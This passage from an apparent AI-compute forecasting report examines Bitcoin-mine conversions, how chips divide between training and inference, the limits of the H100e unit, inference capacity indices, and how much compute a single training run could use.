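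Bitcoin miners have no GPUs to reuse, but they have large grid connections, which AI companies badly need. Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner, has been converting sites for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In February 2025 the two companies expanded their agreements to about 590 megawatts of computing equipment at six sites. When CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific that July, it put the miner's total power at about 1.3 gigawatts. Shareholders later rejected the deal.

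Treating the whole 1.3 gigawatts as AI capacity would badly inflate the count. If every chip were a B200, the power formula used for other datacentres would give about 580,000 chips, or 1.5 million H100e. The 590 megawatts under contract, which exclude cooling, would support only about 290,000 B200s, or 0.7 million H100e. Some of the difference is extra cooling, since a converted site may need more than the formula's 10%, but much of it is power for Bitcoin machines or for space without an AI customer.

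The contracted figure can also be too high for a given date. Converting a site means removing the mining machines, installing cooling, backup power and fast networks, and sometimes constructing a new building. During that work, the site may have a signed AI contract and a large grid connection but no running AI chips.

Bitcoin mining uses so much electricity that mistaking even a small share of it for AI could cause a large error. Researchers at Cambridge estimated in 2025 that it used about 138 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 16 gigawatts. If a forecaster attributed 5% of that to AI and converted it at OpenAI's 2025 rate, they would overestimate the stock by about 0.7 million H100e. Forecasters could also miss real accelerators by excluding converted sites that an old list of datacentres may still describe as Bitcoin mines.

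## Adding inference chips to training chips

The roughly 39 million H100e sold by September 2026 include chips that train models and chips that run them. Most of these chips can do both, so the total doesn't divide neatly into a training stock and an inference stock. But two chips with the same H100e rating can produce very different amounts of text, and only a small fraction of the world's chips can work on any one training run.

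### What each job needs from the hardware

In training, thousands of chips work on the same model. Each chip calculates how the parameters should change based on its share of the data, and the chips must combine their results before starting the next step. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters produces two terabytes of changes at every step. A slow connection or a broken chip can delay all the others, so developers prefer to train on one campus with very fast links.

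A trained model can run on a few chips or a single rack. Its copies don't need to exchange data with each other, so a company can spread them over many sites.

Within one copy of a model, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on an Nvidia rack of 72 GB200s (B200s sold together with CPUs). The rack can first process all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the user's prompt in parallel, so arithmetic speed is the limit. It then generates the reply one token at a time, and has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. The parameters take up 500 GB and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes per second, so each pass takes at least 0.87 milliseconds, however fast the chips can calculate.

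Serving many users together spreads that cost, because one pass through the parameters can produce a token for every user. If B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the times in milliseconds are roughly:

arithmetic = 1.5 × B

memory = 869 + 0.5 × B

The rack can do arithmetic and access memory at the same time, so its speed depends on whichever takes longer. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and memory access takes 919, so the arithmetic circuits are idle five-sixths of the time. At 869 users the two take equally long, and beyond that faster memory no longer helps. Real racks are slower. Epoch fitted its calculation to 111 measured runs of an earlier Kimi model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

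AI agents also need a lot of memory. The chips keep a working record of the conversation so far, and SemiAnalysis explained that in long conversations, operators may have to move part of it to slower storage and fetch it back when the agent continues.

### Few chips do only one job

Chip makers do market some models for one job more than the other. The table compares several of them using the makers' specifications:

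| Chip | Usual role | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Memory speed per H100e | Largest tightly linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | Inference, smaller training runs | 0.8 | 4.1 | 256 |
| TPU v6e | Inference, smaller training runs | 1.6 | 1.8 | 256 |
| TPU v5p | Large training runs | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8,960 |
| H100 | General | 3.35 | 3.4 | 8 |
| H200 | General | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8 |
| B300 in an NVL72 rack | General | 8.0 | 3.2 | 72 |

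(The group sizes aren't strictly comparable, because a TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, while every Nvidia chip in a group can reach every other at full speed.)

The main differences between the TPUs are price and the number of chips that can be linked together. Epoch estimates that Google pays less than half as much for a v5e as for a v5p, and a model that serves customers rarely needs thousands of linked chips. Memory speed doesn't determine which TPU is good for inference, since by that measure the v5p would be the inference chip and the v6e would be the worst choice in the table.

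Some chips are more specialised. Amazon built Inferentia for inference, and Meta uses its MTIA chips mainly to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Groq puts a small amount of very fast memory on the processor, which is good for writing replies quickly but bad for training large models. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* treats Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova as the main rivals to Nvidia's GPUs when a single user wants very fast replies. None of these chips makes up much of the world's computing power.

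Most of the stock is general-purpose. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips alone made up about three-fifths of the H100e in Epoch's January 2026 table. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported results for their successor in standard industry tests of training, further training by reinforcement learning, and running agents, all on the same platform.

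A chip's name is also a poor guide to whether it is used for training or inference. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported that an Amazon chip named after training slightly outperformed Nvidia's best Blackwell system in an inference test. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* noted that Anthropic runs its Claude models on TPUs, Trainiums and Nvidia GPUs at the same time.

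The split between training and inference depends on how chips are used, and it can change within a day. A developer can serve customers on a cluster in the afternoon and run experiments on it overnight, when fewer people are sending requests. When a newer cluster takes over the large training runs, the old one can move to inference for the rest of its life. A fixed percentage of the stock labelled "training chips" would therefore reflect how developers schedule their work more than it would identify a distinct set of hardware.

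### The same H100e, very different output

H100e measures peak arithmetic, so it is a reasonable unit for training but a poor one for inference. The simplest example is the H100 and H200, which have the same H100e rating. IFP, an American think tank, pointed out that both contain the same processor die. However, the H200 has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five older stacks.

How much the extra memory helps depends on the workload. Wing put the gain from faster memory at 1.9× on chips with equal arithmetic speed. Figures from Amazon's cloud division, relayed in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), imply that an H200 produces only about 9% more than an H100. Both could be right, because the Kimi example shows that faster memory can nearly double output when memory is the bottleneck but adds nothing when arithmetic is.

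#### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

Epoch published a new unit for inference on 9 November 2026. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. It fixes a workload, models how much of that work each type of chip can do, and expresses the answer relative to Nvidia's GB300 (a B300 sold with a CPU). The capacity of a fleet is then:

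inference capacity = number of chips of each type × that type's score, added up over all types

The results are a long way from the H100e ratings. According to Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an ordinary eight-chip server, which puts the eight-chip version at about 13 times an H100:

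| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Modelled capacity for agents (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 2.5 | about 13 |
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack | 2.5 | about 25 |

A million H100s would therefore count as 400,000 GB300s by arithmetic throughput but only 40,000 by this index. The bottom two rows pose a harder problem for anyone counting chips, because they describe the same silicon. Even a perfect count of B300s would leave their inference capacity uncertain by a factor of nearly two unless the forecaster also knew how many were in the large racks.

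The gap is so wide because several advantages multiply. A B300 has 288 GB of memory to an H100's 80 GB, so it can keep the records of many more long conversations. It can also calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, which an H100 can't, and at 4 bits it does about 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, 7.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed. A group of 72 B300s can divide a large model between them, so each chip has fewer parameters to fetch for each token.

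A measured test also supports this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays real coding-agent sessions to find how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reported a 20× lead for the GB300 over the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The test's main score is agents per megawatt, and a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H100, so a 20× lead on that score would be about 40× per chip.

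#### Why inference capacity grew 4.6×

Li combined the index with chip sales to calculate that capacity for running agents grew 4.6× over the year and 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Inference capacity per H100e therefore grew about 1.77× (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

A change in the mix of chips could produce a gain of that size on its own. Suppose the world had only H100s and GB300s, and each H100e of GB300s provided about ten times as much agentic inference as an H100. If GB300s rose from 40% to 80% of the stock's computing power, measured in H100e, agentic inference capacity per H100e would grow by a factor of 1.78, from 4.6 to 8.2 times an H100's.

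The real change in Blackwell's share was smaller. On the revenue estimates, Blackwell made up a little over a third of the world's H100e in autumn 2025 and about half in autumn 2026. The rest of the gain would have to come from newer TPUs, the first Vera Rubin systems and the move from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks.

The extra growth may not continue at this rate. In the two-chip example, going from 80% to 100% GB300s would add only another 22%. After that, inference capacity would grow no faster than H100e until another generation of chips made a similar jump.

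The growth rate also depends on the workload and the method. In May 2026, before the index existed, Epoch AI calculated that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4× per year for a fixed model and prompt length. It had found that arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4× per year and memory speed 4.1×, and reasoned that the slower of the two would limit growth in the long run. Over three years, capacity would grow 39-fold at 3.4× per year and 97-fold at 4.6×.

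Even one machine's output can't be given as a single figure, because it depends on how many requests the machine handles at once. Nexithon Technologies compared two results for Vera Rubin racks in an industry test in November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, which suits work that can wait, a rack produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, which suits people watching the screen for a reply, it produced about 800 in total, or 161 for each user.

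Better storage can also raise output without any new chips. WEKA, which sells storage software, and the cloud company Nebius ran coding sessions for eight hours on one server with eight B300s. When the server could save old conversation records to shared storage instead of recalculating them, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens. Both companies profit from that finding, and the comparison was with a server without such storage, so a well-run datacentre would gain less.

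### How much could train one model?

For training, H100e has the opposite fault. It describes each chip's speed well enough, but the world total is far more than any developer could use for one run. The most generous calculation is:

operations in one run = H100e × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

At 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 40% utilisation, 20 million H100e would do about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The speed is the H100's peak with 16-bit numbers. Training entirely with 8-bit numbers would double the total at the same utilisation.

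Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Later models have probably used more, but even a run of 10²⁷ would be less than 2% of the theoretical total. The next table applies the same formula to smaller groups of chips:

| Chips used for 100 days | H100e (million) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
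| All chips running, with a one-quarter lag | 16 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips used by the five best-supplied developers | under 8 | under 2.8 × 10²⁸ |
| All chips used by OpenAI | 1.7 | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| The Amazon site in New Carlisle, mid-2026 | 0.7 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is the most realistic limit for a run on one campus in the first half of 2026. By November, SpaceX's Colossus 2 had become the largest site. Epoch AI put Huawei's datacentre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The Inner Mongolia site would need 11% of Huawei's 910Cs, or roughly 77,000 H100e, which implies about 1.1 million H100e for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 could therefore do 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days.

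Developers can train a model across several datacentres if they have enough fibre between sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model. The size of a developer's whole fleet is harder to get around, because a faster network doesn't give the developer access to chips that belong to competitors or serve other companies' customers.

#### Who is using the rest

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. This was 20% to 30% of the computing power then running, and OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but their leading AI laboratories may have used only around half of that, or about 15% of the world's computing power. The five developers together would then have used 35% to 45%. Epoch considers these shares more tentative than its sales data.

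Google and Meta use much of their computing capacity for other work. Google devotes half of its capacity to its cloud business and uses some of the rest for recommender systems, which choose the search results, videos and advertisements people see. Outside estimates put about half of Meta's mid-2025 fleet on recommender systems and half on frontier AI, though Meta gave frontier AI much higher priority later that year. Recommender systems bring in most of both companies' revenue, so neither company could switch them all off for 100 days to train a model.

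A developer's share is also hard to define. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch thinks that including the chips used for this would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. But OpenAI doesn't control those chips, so it couldn't use them for training.

The shares for the end of 2025 are probably too low for late 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that OpenAI's spending was growing 3× per year and that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the $1.70 to $2.00 per H100e-hour that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, that would rent 2.3 to 2.7 million H100e. This is 7% to 9% of the 31 million running with a one-quarter lag, up from Anthropic's share of about 6% at the end of 2025. The newer share could be higher, because Anthropic rents many TPUs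 and Trainiums, which often cost less per H100e than Nvidia's chips.

A forecast that multiplies the world total by a fixed share will therefore become less accurate over time. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. By then the two companies could grow only slightly faster than the chip industry.

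### How developers divide their own chips

A developer has many more chips than its biggest training run uses. Developers need chips to serve customers, to train the models they will release, and to do research, which includes small experiments, failed runs and tests of new methods. No developer regularly publishes how its chips are divided among these uses.

The best public evidence concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing that year, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Less than half of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of the models it released. If the same split applied at the end of 2025, about 1.2 million of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e would have been doing research and training. If one large run had used a fifth of those for 100 days, it would have done about 8 × 10²⁶ operations.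 This run is hypothetical, but it shows how a company with 1.7 million H100e can end up with a run not much bigger than Grok 4's.

The 2024 split may be out of date. OpenAI now has many more paying customers, and agents use far more tokens than people chatting do. Research has also started to include a lot of inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers had been doubling roughly every month. A chip running one of those agents is doing inference, but an accountant could reasonably classify it under research.

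#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to tell which chips are used for training. The model generates many attempts at a problem, such as proving a theorem or writing a piece of code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the model's parameters to make good attempts more likely. Generating the attempts involves the same work as answering a customer and has the same memory bottleneck.

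Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter (the parameters the model uses for that token), and learning from it takes about six. By arithmetic alone, writing is a quarter of the work. But suppose the chips reach 40% of their peak speed when learning and only 10% when writing. The time needed is then in the ratio:

writing : learning = (2 ÷ 0.10) : (6 ÷ 0.40) = 20 : 15

Writing the attempts takes 57% of the chip time. At 5% utilisation it would take 73%, and the share rises further if the system discards many attempts without learning from them.

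A forecaster who counts only tightly linked training clusters may therefore underestimate how much compute a developer can put into a model. The chips that generate the attempts need regular copies of the updated parameters, but they don't have to combine results at every step as the learning chips do, so a developer could spread them over several sites or use older chips. The single-campus limit in the table applies fully only to the rest of training.

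A count of arithmetic operations will also understate the resources a run used. Two runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations can occupy very different numbers of chips for very different lengths of time if one consists mostly of reinforcement learning.

### What forecasting models do

Some models give training and inference separate roles. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, converts investment in chips and research into a stock of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A simulated planner chooses the investments and divides this stock between training larger models and running more copies of existing ones, so the same computing power can't be used for both. The scale of training mainly determines which tasks AI can do, and the scale of inference mainly determines how many digital workers are available to do them.

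A simpler forecast needs to reduce the world total before using it as a limit on training. Dividing by ten is a reasonable rule for the end of 2025. This reduces 16 million running H100e to 1.6 million, almost exactly the size of OpenAI's whole fleet. That limit is still too high, because OpenAI also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. The divisor should shrink over time if the leading developers keep growing faster than the rest of the industry.

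Estimates of how many copies of an AI could run usually have the opposite aim, so they leave the total uncut. Epoch AI's calculation in May assumed that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power, did nothing but run Kimi K2.6. If each user receives 35 tokens per second, its results imply these limits:

| Length of prompt (tokens) | Output (tokens per second) | Simultaneous users or agents |
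|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Moving half the chips to training would halve every figure in the last column. Prompt length changes those figures by a factor of 40, so an error in the training share matters much less than an error about what the agents are doing. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cited an upper limit of nearly 2 billion agents from a separate Epoch report, which holds only if the agents run on cheap models.

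The combined count is the right starting point for an estimate like this, because almost any accelerator can run a copy of a model and the copies don't have to be in the same place. It also suits questions about the whole industry, such as how much memory and electricity its chips need or which countries have them, since an H100 uses the same power supply and the same export licence whether it trains models or runs them. It suits one unusual question about training too: what could happen if a government or a single company took control of most of the world's chips. Even then, it could not use the 7 × 10²⁸ operations for training until it had connected the sites and stopped the chips' other work.
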